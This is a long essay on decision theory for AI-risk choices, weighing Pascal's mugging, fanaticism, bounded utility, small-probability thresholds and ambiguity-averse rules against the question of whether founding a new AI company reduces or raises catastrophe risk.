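A company's market share is a poor guide to its gradual influence on safety. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a contest function to divide profits between two firms, so a firm that is behind still earns something. But in the model, the risk of disaster depends only on how advanced the leader's technology is. A follower can therefore take a good share of the profits without directly changing the risk, although it may spur the leader on.

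### One-in-a-million chances in ordinary life

Even chances this small may be worth acting on. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022), Gregory Lewis argues that people routinely and sensibly act on chances of about one in a million. Pilots train for engine failures that they will probably never face, although engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Astronomers search for asteroids large enough to destroy civilisation, although the chance of such an impact is roughly one in a million to one in ten million per century.

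Lewis also notes that people can make almost any sensible precaution look pointless by dividing it into small enough pieces. By his rough estimate, crossing a road without looking causes about 8 serious injuries per million crossings, yet nobody thinks pedestrians should stop looking.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and coined the term "Pascal's mugging", makes a similar point about large projects. When many people work on something that either succeeds or fails, each can add only a little to the chance of success. If 10,000 people together lower the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, the average contribution is 1 in 200,000. Yudkowsky would worry only if the whole project had a tiny chance of success.

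This is a good answer to a safety researcher who feels that one more person can't matter, since the next person may contribute less than the average but probably not thousands of times less. The answer is weaker for the founder of a new AI company, because the company also adds race pressure, whereas a pilot who does an extra hour of training does not make other airlines cut their maintenance. In the earlier formula, a company with a one-in-a-million chance of cutting the risk by 10 percentage points breaks even only if that pressure raises the risk by no more than a hundred-thousandth of a point. A frontier company would very likely raise it by more.

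Readers of Lewis's post raised a second difficulty. Engineers know roughly how often engines fail because they have counted the failures, but anyone estimating the chance that a year of AI safety research prevents a catastrophe is multiplying several guesses. Lewis agreed that this matters, but would rather lower the estimate than refuse to use one.

### The leverage penalty

In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky also considers a way to start with a low estimate, a "leverage penalty" on claims to exceptional influence that builds on an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. If one person decides the fate of N people, at most one of those N can be that person, so before looking at the evidence, anyone should put their own chance of being the one at about 1 in N. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky)* puts this as "who am I to have such a great impact upon events?" The penalty cancels out the number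 of people at stake, since a 1 in N chance of helping N people is worth about as much as helping one person for certain.

Yudkowsky saw that the penalty could be too strong. Suppose a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives, a number with more zeros than anyone could write down, and the listener gives the offer a correspondingly small chance of being real. The listener would apparently have to keep disbelieving the offer even after the stranger snapped his fingers and a giant silhouette appeared.

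The problem is far milder for AI, because only about eight billion people are alive. A starting chance of 1 in 8 billion is what remains after halving certainty about 33 times, and evidence can undo those halvings. If the head of one of ten leading AI companies is sure to decide the outcome, and nothing suggests which one, each of the ten has a 1 in 10 chance. Somebody who has not yet founded a company has much less evidence to raise their starting chance, and founders are prone to overconfidence. Counting everyone who might live in future would make the starting chance far lower, but most of that reduction comes from how unlikely it is to be alive at such an early and influential time, and everyone alive today has excellent evidence that they are.

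One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked what bystanders should think if they overhear the stranger's offer. The stranger isn't claiming that the bystanders have special influence, so they might find the stranger more believable than the listener does, on the same evidence. The natural fix is to penalise the claim that the listener is so important, whoever is judging it. A founder and a sceptical investor would then start from the same low probability, and both would raise it only for evidence such as the company's computing power, the quality of its staff or safety methods that its rivals have adopted.

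## Whether tiny chances of enormous stakes should govern a decision

A leverage penalty makes the stranger's offer less believable, but it does not change the rule that makes the offer dangerous, which is to maximise expected value. Under that rule, a large enough prize makes up for any probability above zero, however small, and a person who thinks the whole future depends on AI should give up almost anything for a very slight chance of improving that future. Philosophers have argued hard over whether to accept this, and few are comfortable with their own position.

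### From the mugger's wallet to the future of humanity

Yudkowsky posed the problem of Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. A stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him with something far more valuable. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the stranger asks how likely he thinks repayment is, and only then names the reward. If Pascal says one in a trillion, a promise of ten trillion times the wallet's value is worth ten wallets in expectation. Pascal maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

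Bostrom's mugger needs magic to deliver on that scale, but Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* tells a version without it. A man in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. He says the brewery whose beer the descendant is drinking also develops vaccines, but is £2 short on its electricity bill, and that buying one more pint would let it finish a vaccine in time. The descendant gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and, if it is, gives the rest of the story a one-in-a-million chance, so the whole story has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true. But the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years, long enough for ten quadrillion people to live, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

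Pascal objects that there is a 99 per cent chance humanity will die out from some other cause. This reduces the pint's expected value to a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days. (Balfour's mugger says 200, but he also says that a life lasts about 20,000 days.) Pascal pays because that is still a bargain for £2.

The mugger then warns Pascal that every ordinary action slightly changes the chance of extinction. On the way to one shop, Pascal might crash into an envoy who is about to agree a peace treaty. Pascal replies that he can make up an equally silly story in favour of that shop, such as its calming blue packaging stopping a future politician from doing something rash. The mugger points out that the two stories are unlikely to be exactly as probable as each other. With stakes this large, even the smallest difference in probability determines which shop Pascal should choose.

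The mugger's figure of ten quadrillion lives comes from serious work on the long-term future. Bostrom has given several enormously different estimates of how many people might live if humanity avoids an early end.

| Bostrom's assumption | Possible lives | Cut in extinction risk worth one life |
|---|---:|---:|
| People stay on Earth for another billion years | 10^16 | 1 in 10^16 |
| People settle the Virgo Supercluster, a vast group of galaxies | 10^23 | 1 in 10^23 |
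| An interstellar civilisation runs human minds as software | 10^52 | 1 in 10^52 |

Bostrom's best-known calculation uses the last figure. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, quotes it as an example of what troubles people about this reasoning. Suppose the figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right. Even then, Bostrom says, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (The multiplication actually gives 10^30 lives, which is ten billion times more than that.)

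One objection is that these figures rest on the assumption that humanity will be safe once it gets through the present danger. If every future century also carried a one-in-ten risk of extinction, people who survived this one could expect only about another thousand years. A believer in the large figures can reply that even a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of a future with 10^52 lives is worth 10^34 lives. But this repeats the mugger's argument, with the tiny chance now applied to how many lives the future will hold.

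### What fanaticism says exactly

Christian Tarsney, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, defines the two opposed positions as claims about what rationality requires. Let *g* be any good outcome, *b* any worse one and *p* any probability above zero.

- **Fanaticism:** for every *g*, *b* and *p*, there is some outcome *G* so good that a rational person must prefer a chance *p* or more of *G*, with *b* otherwise, to getting *g* for certain.
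- **Anti-fanaticism:** there are some *g*, *b* and *p* for which a rational person must prefer *g* for certain to a chance *p* or less of *G*, with *b* otherwise, however good *G* is.

Both have a counterpart for disasters, where the question is how much to give up to avoid a tiny chance of something terrible. A person can also reject both and accept permissivism, the view that rationality requires neither attitude.

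If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, anyone who maximises expected value must accept fanaticism. Fanaticism is weaker than expected value maximisation, since it claims only that some prize is large enough to justify a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning it. It doesn't imply that 10^16 lives, or even 10^52, would be enough. Someone who accepts fanaticism therefore still has to show that the future is valuable enough to justify a particular gamble on AI.

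### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that the view follows from trades almost everyone would make. A 99 per cent chance of saving ten billion people is surely better than saving one life for certain, and a 98 per cent chance of saving some vastly greater number is better still. Each further trade cuts the chance of success by 1 per cent of its current value and raises the payoff by enough to make the trade worthwhile. The chance of saving anybody falls below one in a million after 1,375 trades, and below one in a trillion after another 1,375. If every gamble is better than the one before, the last must be better than saving one life for certain.

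Nick Beckstead, who first put forward this continuum argument, and Teruji Thomas identify three possible responses to it. A person can accept the final gamble, which they call recklessness. A person can instead be timid and refuse one of the trades no matter how much the payoff grows, or deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, explains why Beckstead and Thomas think timidity has a strange consequence. Suppose one policy has a 98 per cent chance of creating a trillion happy lives, and another has a 1 per cent chance of creating a thousand. The first is obviously better. Now add a distant galaxy that neither policy can affect, where a thousand happy people will live in exactly the cases in which the first policy would succeed. The choice is now between a 98 per cent chance of slightly over a trillion lives and a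 99 per cent chance of a thousand. If people in another galaxy are irrelevant to the choice, the first policy must still be better. But a timid person has to refuse some trade of this kind, and so has to let the distant galaxy affect the decision.

Wilkinson adds a dilemma for anyone who prefers saving one life for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, however large. Suppose they would give up some lesser benefit, such as curing a headache, for such a chance. If all the payoffs are multiplied by the same number until the headache matters as much as the life, their preference reverses, although the choice has the same structure. If they would give up no lesser benefit, then somewhere between one in a million and certainty are two probabilities, as close together as one likes, where the faintest benefit at the higher is at least as good as any benefit at the lower. Neither result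 is attractive, though a person who already accepts a limit on value will probably not mind the first very much.

Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* offers an argument I expect more people to find persuasive, because it starts from what is good for each person at risk.

A volcano threatens two islands, and a rescue boat has time to reach only one. One person is on the small island, which the captain can certainly reach. Four people are on the large one, but because of the sea, the boat has only a one-in-three chance of getting there.

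Suppose nobody knows which of the five is on which island. Heading for the small island gives each of them a 1 in 5 chance of rescue, while heading for the large one gives each of them a 4/5 × 1/3, or 4 in 15, chance, which is better for everybody. Learning who is where shouldn't change the answer, since it doesn't matter who gets saved. By the same reasoning, the large island is the better choice whenever its population, multiplied by the chance of reaching it, exceeds the population of the small one. With enough people on the large island, this is true even if the chance of reaching it is one in a trillion.

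Wilkinson considers a different argument the most powerful. It relies on stochastic dominance, a principle hardly anybody disputes. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. The argument's example is a person who prefers saving one life for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of a vast prize. This person cares about the total value of the world, including the past, and is very unsure how well life went in the Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilisation that archaeologists know little about.

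Saving one life for certain determines whether the total reaches a given target only if everything else falls short of it by less than one life. If the plausible totals are spread over a billion lives, the chance of that is roughly one in a billion. The long shot makes the difference whenever everything else falls short and the long shot succeeds, which is usually far more likely. For this to be more likely at every target, including very low ones, extreme totals must be more likely than an ordinary bell curve allows. Given the right kind of uncertainty, the long shot has the better chance of reaching any given target, so stochastic dominance favors it.

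But suppose the person could first spend years studying the Indus Valley and find out exactly how much value it contained. Whatever they learned, they would no longer be uncertain and would prefer the certain life again. So they must take the long shot today, knowing that any result of the research would lead them to reject it. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

### The case against fanaticism

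Most people's first objection to fanaticism is that it is unbelievable. Tarsney imagines a choice between a guarantee of hundreds of millions of years of prosperity and justice, and a gamble that has a one in 10^100 chance of producing something even better and otherwise ends in annihilation. Very few people would take the gamble, however good the prize.

Wilkinson replies that people's intuitions about small chances are poor. In experiments, people judged an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk, and jurors convicted as readily on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. This is a fair point, but it also weakens Wilkinson's own case, because the later steps of the continuum argument rely on people's intuitions about tiny chances too.

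A more serious objection comes from the St Petersburg game, an eighteenth-century puzzle. A coin is tossed until it lands tails. The game saves 2 lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), and there are infinitely many possibilities, so the expected value is infinite. But every actual result is finite, so a person who maximises expected value must prefer a ticket for the game to any result it could give. Fanaticism leads to the same problem without assuming that we should maximise expected value, because it guarantees an endless supply of prizes good enough to build a similar game.

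An opponent can exploit someone who always maximizes the expected number of lives saved. Suppose Alice holds a ticket that saves 2, 4, 8 or more lives, depending on coin flips. After seeing her result, she may swap it for a ticket to a fresh game whose prizes are each two lives smaller. She will swap, because whatever she has won is finite and the new ticket has infinite expected value. Since she knows this in advance, she will accept an offer to cancel the swap in return for one life off each of her original prizes, because losing one life is better than losing two. However the coins land, she saves one person fewer than if she had kept her original ticket and declined to swap.

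Alice's defenders can say that a game with infinitely many possible results is an unfair test, since plenty of sensible principles fail when infinity is involved. Russell doesn't think these cases are so easy to set aside, because there are infinitely many live possibilities for what our universe is like, and Wilkinson's own Indus Valley argument uses a distribution with infinitely many outcomes.

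That argument has a worse problem. It assumes that if the long shot is no better given any possible answer to a question, it is no better before the answer is known. Russell shows that this assumption and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false. If one of two separate St Petersburg games has slightly better prizes, it is the better game by stochastic dominance. But once anyone learns what it has paid, the payment is finite and so no better than playing the other game. A fanatic therefore breaks the rule that Wilkinson accuses opponents of fanaticism of breaking.

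Restricting the rule to questions with finitely many answers removes the contradiction. With some further assumptions, the restricted rule again supports fanaticism about prizes or disasters, if not both. Russell considers this position unstable and doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. That seems the right verdict on the theory, but people who have to make decisions still need a rule that neither gives in to the mugger nor leads to the paradoxes.

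### Limiting how much an outcome can count

Economists' usual solution is bounded utility, under which outcomes can keep getting better but their weight in decisions never passes a limit. For example, suppose the utility of saving *x* lives is *x* ÷ (*x* + 1 billion). Saving a thousand lives then has a utility of about one in a million, saving a billion has a utility of one half, and saving any number has a utility below 1. Saving a thousand people for certain is therefore better than a chance of less than about one in a million of saving any number of people, however large. Someone with this utility function would refuse to pay the mugger and would place a finite value on the St Petersburg game.

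The drawback is that the importance of saving someone depends on how many other people there are. If a billion good lives already count towards the total, saving another thousand adds only a quarter as much utility as it would starting from zero. A person might then have to study ancient Egypt to decide what to do today. Philosophers have long used this objection against theories of population ethics.

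Bounded utility also restrains arguments about extinction less than it first appears to. Tarsney points out that survival already has a substantial probability and that work on extinction risks shifts it slightly, so people deciding whether to do that work are not choosing between a certain benefit and a tiny chance of survival. Suppose the baseline risk of extinction is 30 per cent, extinction scores 0, and survival leads to 10^16 lives, which score almost 1. Saving a thousand people now adds one-millionth to the score if humanity dies out, but practically nothing if it survives, because the score is then already near its limit. Its expected value is therefore 0.3 millionths. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth almost one-millionth, more than three times as much.

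By expected value alone, a much smaller cut of one in ten trillion would be enough, so the limit still makes a big difference. Oddly, though, the safer humanity already is, the smaller the cut in risk needed to take priority over saving people now. If the baseline risk were only 1 per cent, a cut of just over one in a hundred million would outweigh the thousand lives.

### Ignoring small probabilities

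A simpler proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which such men did not worry about. The philosopher Bradley Monton sets the threshold far lower, at about one in two quadrillion. The philosopher Nick Smith would let it vary with the decision. Wilkinson notes that in the version Smith prefers, if there are finitely many outcomes, the threshold is always below the probability of the least likely one. This version therefore solves the St Petersburg problem but does not rule out fanaticism.

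Smith argues that no practical rule can demand infinite precision. If people may ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero, they must also be allowed to ignore outcomes within some margin of error above zero. Wilkinson replies that this wider rule would need its own margin, and so would each rule after it, until people could ignore every outcome.

Monton argues that maximising expected value works over a long enough run of gambles, but that nobody lives long enough for one-in-a-trillion chances to succeed. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when people make decisions about their own lives, but thinks it has less in ethics, where countless people make separate decisions and the gains can average out across all of them. This reply works for charities testing many unrelated treatments, but less well for AI, because most of the gambles concern the same event. Even if a thousand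 groups each try to make the arrival of superintelligence go well, there will be only one outcome.

Ignoring small probabilities also makes decisions depend on how people group them. Suppose 10,000 people each have an independent one-in-ten-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. Under Buffon's rule, or any other threshold above one in ten million, each should treat their effort as useless. Yet together they have about a one-in-a-thousand chance, which Buffon would take seriously. Conversely, a company with a 5 per cent chance of being pivotal could divide that chance among a thousand equally likely ways of being pivotal, each with a chance of 1 in 20,000. If it ignored them one by one, it would conclude that it had no chance of being pivotal.

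The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs objects that the rule also permits appalling risks. A person who ignores probabilities below one in a million would expose any number of people to a one-in-two-million chance of death for a penny.

More careful versions avoid some of these problems. Tail discounting ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and trims a small share, such as 0.01 per cent, from each end, so it no longer matters how finely anyone describes the outcomes. But Petra Kosonen shows that people who follow the rule can still be led through a series of choices that leaves them worse off, as Alice was. And because it trims only the ends, tail discounting gives full weight to a tiny change in the middle, such as a cut in the risk of extinction from 30 per cent to 29.9999 per cent.

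To rule out these small shifts too, a person would have to prefer some certain improvement to any sufficiently small change in probability, whatever the starting odds. Pietro Cibinel has argued that those who ignore small probabilities can avoid fanaticism only by ranking options in a circle, and Tarsney proves a more general result. Suppose someone will always save a thousand lives for certain, even if doing so adds a 1 per cent chance of a much greater loss. Imagine a hundred equally likely futures and a hundred trades. Each trade saves a thousand people in every future but loses 100,000 lives in one of them, a different one each time. The person accepts every trade because they consider each one an improvement, but by the end each future has gained 100,000 lives and lost 100,000, leaving no net change.

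With a threshold of one in a million, the circle would take a million trades, and nobody is likely to meet an opponent willing to make that many. Still, it is hard to trust a rule under which every trade can count as an improvement even though the trades lead back to where they started.

### Ignoring the outlandish instead

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, thinks people have been giving the wrong reason for refusing the mugger, namely the tiny chance that he is telling the truth. Imagine a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children and offers, for some pocket change, to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. The chance may be as small as the mugger's, but most people would pay the warlord and refuse the mugger. Snow in Los Angeles fits with everything we know about weather, whereas magic that saves a quadrillion people in another dimension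 would require us to throw out our understanding of the world.

Kaczmarek therefore proposes that people may ignore outlandish outcomes, which could happen only if a theory they barely believe were true, but may not ignore an outcome merely because it is unlikely. This matches ordinary judgement better than any numerical threshold, and it stops the mugger from making up for a less believable story by promising a bigger reward. The proposal is less helpful when experts disagree about which theories deserve belief. Under it, somebody who thought superintelligence was fantasy a few decades ago could have ignored AI risk entirely.

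### Permissivism and background uncertainty

Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should accept permissivism rather than fanaticism's opposite, and should allow a person to have no settled preference between a certain good and a remote chance of a far greater one. A permissivist who also takes Alice's predicament seriously will rule out chasing larger prizes without limit and having preferences that form a cycle. A person may still limit how much outcomes count, and may set that limit high or low, so one person can take a one-in-a-billion chance that another declines without either being irrational.

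In practice, the reasoning about the Indus Valley takes away much of the freedom this may seem to allow. People are very unsure about the total value of the world. They don't know how many animals have ever lived, how good or bad those lives were, or how many other planets have inhabitants. Their choices affect none of this, but it all counts towards the total. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty, and it can make the long shot better by stochastic dominance, a principle that still applies under bounded utility, tail discounting and permissivism.

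Roughly, the long shot is better if its chance is greater than the certain benefit divided by the spread of the background uncertainty, provided the prize is large enough. With a spread of a billion lives, a chance above one in a billion beats saving one person for certain, and a chance above one in a million beats saving a thousand. Wilkinson reports that Tarsney thinks the result covers many realistic choices with chances down to one in a billion, and probably lower. Below the threshold, stochastic dominance doesn't rank the two options, and permissivists may turn the gamble down. So they can agree that preventing extinction is often worth a long shot without accepting that this holds for Bostrom's billionth of a billionth of a percentage point.

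The result depends on adding up the value of all lives everywhere and counting them equally. Someone who cares mainly about the difference they make, rather than the total, has no reason to consider the Indus Valley. The result also depends on how probability is spread across the possible totals, and nobody can check whether extreme totals are as likely as the argument requires.

### Which arguments for building AI are Pascalian

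The relevant probability is the entrant's own chance of making a difference rather than the baseline risk, as the story of the stranger and God's coin illustrated. The company in the earlier example has a 5 per cent chance of being pivotal, which is 500 times Buffon's threshold, the highest of those above. Even its net effect, a cut in risk of 0.22 percentage points, is 22 times that threshold. Ignoring probabilities below these thresholds therefore gives no reason to dismiss the company, and its founders don't need fanaticism to defend it. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, a cut of 0.22 points saves more than 17 million lives in expectation, not counting future generations.

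An individual employee is a more borderline case. The researcher's 1 in 100,000 chance of changing how AI turns out is below Buffon's threshold but about twenty billion times Monton's. The researcher would also have influence in an ordinary way, through a team and then a company, so Kaczmarek's rule gives no reason to ignore that chance. If the background spread is a billion lives, a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving an enormous future would be better than saving several thousand people for certain.

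Employees who ignore chances this small must also ignore the harm they might do. In the earlier example of a company that does net harm, one researcher who makes it slightly more effective adds less than three in a million to the risk of catastrophe, which is also far below Buffon's threshold. If everyone at the company reasoned this way, they would together raise the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point, and none of them would have taken it into account.

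An argument for entering is Pascalian when only the size of the prize could justify acting on so small a chance. One test is to count only people alive today. A one-in-eight-billion chance of saving them all is worth one life in expectation. If a founder's chance is much smaller than that, the case for entering depends on the vast numbers of people who might live later, and every objection to fanaticism applies. A founder who says that 10^52 future lives make any chance worthwhile is arguing like the mugger. That is not true of a founder who expects rivals to copy a particular safety method and can point to occasions when they copied others, even if the chance that this averts a catastrophe is one in a thousand.

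Other arguments start with a respectable chance and become Pascalian when someone subtracts the harm. Kowalczyk, who defends fanaticism, gives a good reason to be wary of acting on it. If a reliable expert says a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, the donation saves 1.25 lives in expectation. But even an excellent expert has some margin of error. If the true chance could be anywhere from 1 to 9 in 400 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, and the donor can't tell whether donating is better than saving one person for certain.

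Entrants to AI development have much wider margins, and theirs include values below zero, where larger stakes only make entering worse.

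## Choosing when the probabilities are themselves uncertain

The founders of an AI company may have a several per cent chance of being pivotal, but they can't say whether it is closer to 1 per cent or to 10. By contrast, the chance that an asteroid will destroy civilisation in the next century is tiny, and astronomers have counted enough asteroids to estimate it roughly. Rules for ignoring small known probabilities don't help the founders, because their chance is neither negligible nor well known.

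*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) retells a famous example of the difference, devised by the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all of them red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in urn B. A player names a colour, draws a ball and wins $100 if the colours match. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer to draw from urn A.

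No single estimate of urn B's contents can explain this. Someone who prefers to bet on black in urn A must think urn B has fewer than 50 black balls. If they also prefer urn A when betting on red, they must think urn B has fewer than 50 red balls. Both can't be true, because urn B holds 100 balls, all of them red or black. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, saw this as deliberate caution. In his view, people in such situations act as if the worst outcome were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies, even though they don't expect it to happen.

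Several rules turn this caution into a procedure. A robustness criterion favours options that do acceptably across many probability estimates over the one that does best on a single estimate. Whether a doubtful founder following such a rule would stay out of AI depends on the rule.

### The running example with ranges

Suppose the founders are confident that being pivotal would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points (d). They think the company's chance of being pivotal (q) is between 1 and 10 per cent, and that if it is not pivotal, it would raise the risk by between 0 and 1 point (a) through race pressure. The table shows the net change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, N = q·d − (1 − q)·a, in percentage points.

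| Chance of being pivotal (q) | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.89 |
| 5.5% | +0.55 | +0.08 | −0.40 |
| 10% | +1.00 | +0.55 | +0.10 |

Staying out scores zero and entering scores +0.08 at the midpoints, so entering is better by a small margin for a founder who maximises expected value. The average is also +0.08 if every value in each range is equally likely and q and a vary independently.

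On the same assumption, the founders have a good reason to find out more before deciding. If they could first learn the true values of q and a, they would enter only when N was positive, which is about 58 per cent of the time, and their expected gain would rise from 0.08 points to 0.20. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.12 points, which is more than the expected gain from entering without it. They may be unable to learn much about q until they have started a company, and they could lose their chance if they delay for long. Still, someone who maximises expected value does not have to treat an uncertain estimate of 5 per cent like a well-supported one, because more research could change the uncertain estimate.

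### Rules that do without a single estimate

The simplest rule is maximin over outcomes, which ranks options by the worst thing that could happen. If u(x, s) is the value of option x when the world turns out to be in state s, the rule is:

choose the x with the highest value of min_s u(x, s)

A catastrophe is possible whether or not the company enters, so the worst outcomes are equal and the rule, which compares only those outcomes, gives no answer. Counting other costs makes the problem worse. A catastrophe that follows the loss of the founders' savings is slightly worse than a catastrophe alone, so the founders would have to stay out to protect their savings. If they expected to make money, they would have to enter.

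John Rawls, the political philosopher who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it suited only special circumstances. In particular, the cautious option should guarantee a minimum that the chooser can live with, and the chooser should have little to gain from doing better. Staying out of AI does not guarantee a founder such a minimum.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's rule, maximin expected utility, applies the same caution to probabilities. The chooser starts with a set, C, of all the probability estimates they consider reasonable. They work out each option's expected value under every estimate P in the set, and judge the option by the lowest result:

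choose the x with the highest value of min_(P in C) E_P[u(x)]

A player who thinks urn B has anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls would value a bet on either colour at $30, but the same bet on urn A at $50. This difference explains the preference Ellsberg described.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from a short list of assumptions about preferences. The most distinctive is that people like to hedge, so if two bets are equally attractive, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, a player who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on has an even chance of winning from urn B, whatever is in it.

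In the running example, the lowest expected result of entering is −0.89, so the founders should stay out. Raising the top of the range for q from 10 to 50 per cent would make no difference, because the rule uses only the least favourable estimate. If the baseline risk doesn't depend on q or a, any venture that does harm on even one reasonable estimate ranks below doing nothing.

But the baseline risk may well depend on them. Suppose the founders don't know which of two worlds they are in. In one, the other developers are reckless, the baseline risk is 60 per cent and entering would cut it by 1 point. In the other, the developers are careful unless somebody provokes them, the baseline risk is 10 per cent and entering would raise it by 0.89 points. The highest risk is 60 per cent if the founders stay out and 59 per cent if they enter, so the same rule now favours entering. An extremely cautious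 person may want to be useful in the most dangerous world even if that means doing some harm in a safer one.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed, compares each option with the best one available in the same circumstances:

regret(x, s) = max_y u(y, s) − u(x, s)

The chooser picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies this rule to climate policy, using 100 different model structures. It averages over the uncertain numbers within each structure and uses regret only to compare results across structures. The resulting robust policy cuts emissions faster. A survey of climate economics, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), describes maximin decisions as often too conservative, which is one reason to prefer a rule that also counts missed opportunities.

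The founders lose at most 0.89 points if they enter when they should have stayed out, and up to 1.00 if they stay out when they should have entered. Minimax regret therefore favours entering, but a small change in the ranges would reverse this. It would favour staying out if a could be as high as 1.2 points, or if q could be no higher than 8 per cent. The result depends entirely on the ends of the ranges, which are probably the figures the founders know least about.

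Strangely, an option that nobody would choose can also change the answer. Suppose the founders could campaign for an international slowdown. The campaign would cut the risk by at most 0.5 points, which it would do in the case where entering does most harm. In the case where entering does most good, it would backfire and raise the risk by 3 points. The campaign has a maximum regret of at least 4, so the founders would reject it. But its availability raises the maximum regret of entering to 1.39, while that of staying out is still 1.00, so the founders should now stay out.

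Robust decision making, a method that researchers at the American think tank RAND developed, is more of a process than a formula. Analysts simulate a plan in thousands of possible futures, look for what the failures have in common, change the plan and test it again. They often score a plan by the share of futures in which it reaches some acceptable level, t:

R(x) = (number of futures in which u(x, s) ≥ t) ÷ (number of futures)

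If the acceptable level, t, is not raising the risk, staying out meets it in every future, and entering meets it in 58 per cent of evenly spread combinations of q and a. If t is a cut in risk of at least 0.1 points, staying out never meets it, and entering does in 48 per cent of combinations. Which option meets t more often therefore depends on the choice of t, and analysts can't get that from the simulations.

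The method is most useful for improving a plan. Entering fails when q is low and a is high, and it never fails if a stays at or below 0.1 points. The founders could look for a version of the company that adds very little race pressure, perhaps by hanging back, as Karnofsky proposed, and agreeing in advance to stop if rivals speed up in response. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* recommends this mixture of robustness and adaptability, on the grounds that preparing for the one to three most likely scenarios is often futile in a complex system. But a rival that has hired staff and bought chips to keep up may not slow down when the company closes.

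The advice to "be robust" is therefore not by itself an argument for staying out. A critic who uses it against an entrant has to say which decision rule they mean and defend the ranges and threshold they put into it.

### Robustness in recent AI strategy

Strategists have recently started applying similar ideas to AI, mostly on behalf of governments. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue against basing American strategy on either winning the race to advanced AI or restricting the technology. They want the United States to prioritize measures that would avoid a strategic disaster however the technology develops, and to keep its long-term options open. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also from RAND, treats resilience and risk management as central to competing in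 AI.

A government can follow this advice without settling whether q is 1 per cent or 10, since protecting its power grid is useful whoever builds advanced AI first. The advice doesn't transfer easily to a founder, who has to decide whether there will be another company.

*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, a 2025 essay, adds that uncertainty about who will win may be safer than confidence. A country that believed its rival was about to win might see defeat as a threat to its existence and take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones. In the running example, anything that makes a state much surer of winning could also greatly increase *a*. Better information can therefore carry a risk for founders as well as a benefit, because rivals may have it too.

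A responsible scaling policy like Anthropic's is the closest thing companies have to a robust plan. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that these policies are strong at controlling what one organisation releases but weak at adapting to events elsewhere. It recommends robust decision making instead of planning on a single set of assumptions, which leads to gridlock when people disagree about the assumptions and overconfidence when they agree. This is a fair criticism of the case for entering, because a company could follow its own policy perfectly and still have no plan for a rival releasing a dangerous model.

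Regulators could supply some of what the companies lack. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to act early and adjust quickly as conditions change. If they could, a founder's mistake about race pressure would be easier to correct, and the worst outcome of entering would be less bad.

### Why an impressive estimate from a weak model should shrink

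Founders who calculate that their company would cut the risk by 0.22 points should not simply believe the figure, even if they don't tend to exaggerate. Karnofsky made this argument about charities in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011).

A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not as good as one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, dealt with this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews, each at the site's average of 3.66 stars, to every beer's real ones. By the same formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

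A company's effect on extinction risk has no reviews to count, so GiveWell used a more general formula. It had asked Amodei, long before Anthropic existed, to work out the mathematics. Let m₀ be the average effect of similar projects and s₀ the spread (standard deviation) of their effects. Let m₁ be the new estimate and s₁ its typical error. If both follow bell curves, then:

adjusted estimate = (m₀/s₀² + m₁/s₁²) ÷ (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²)

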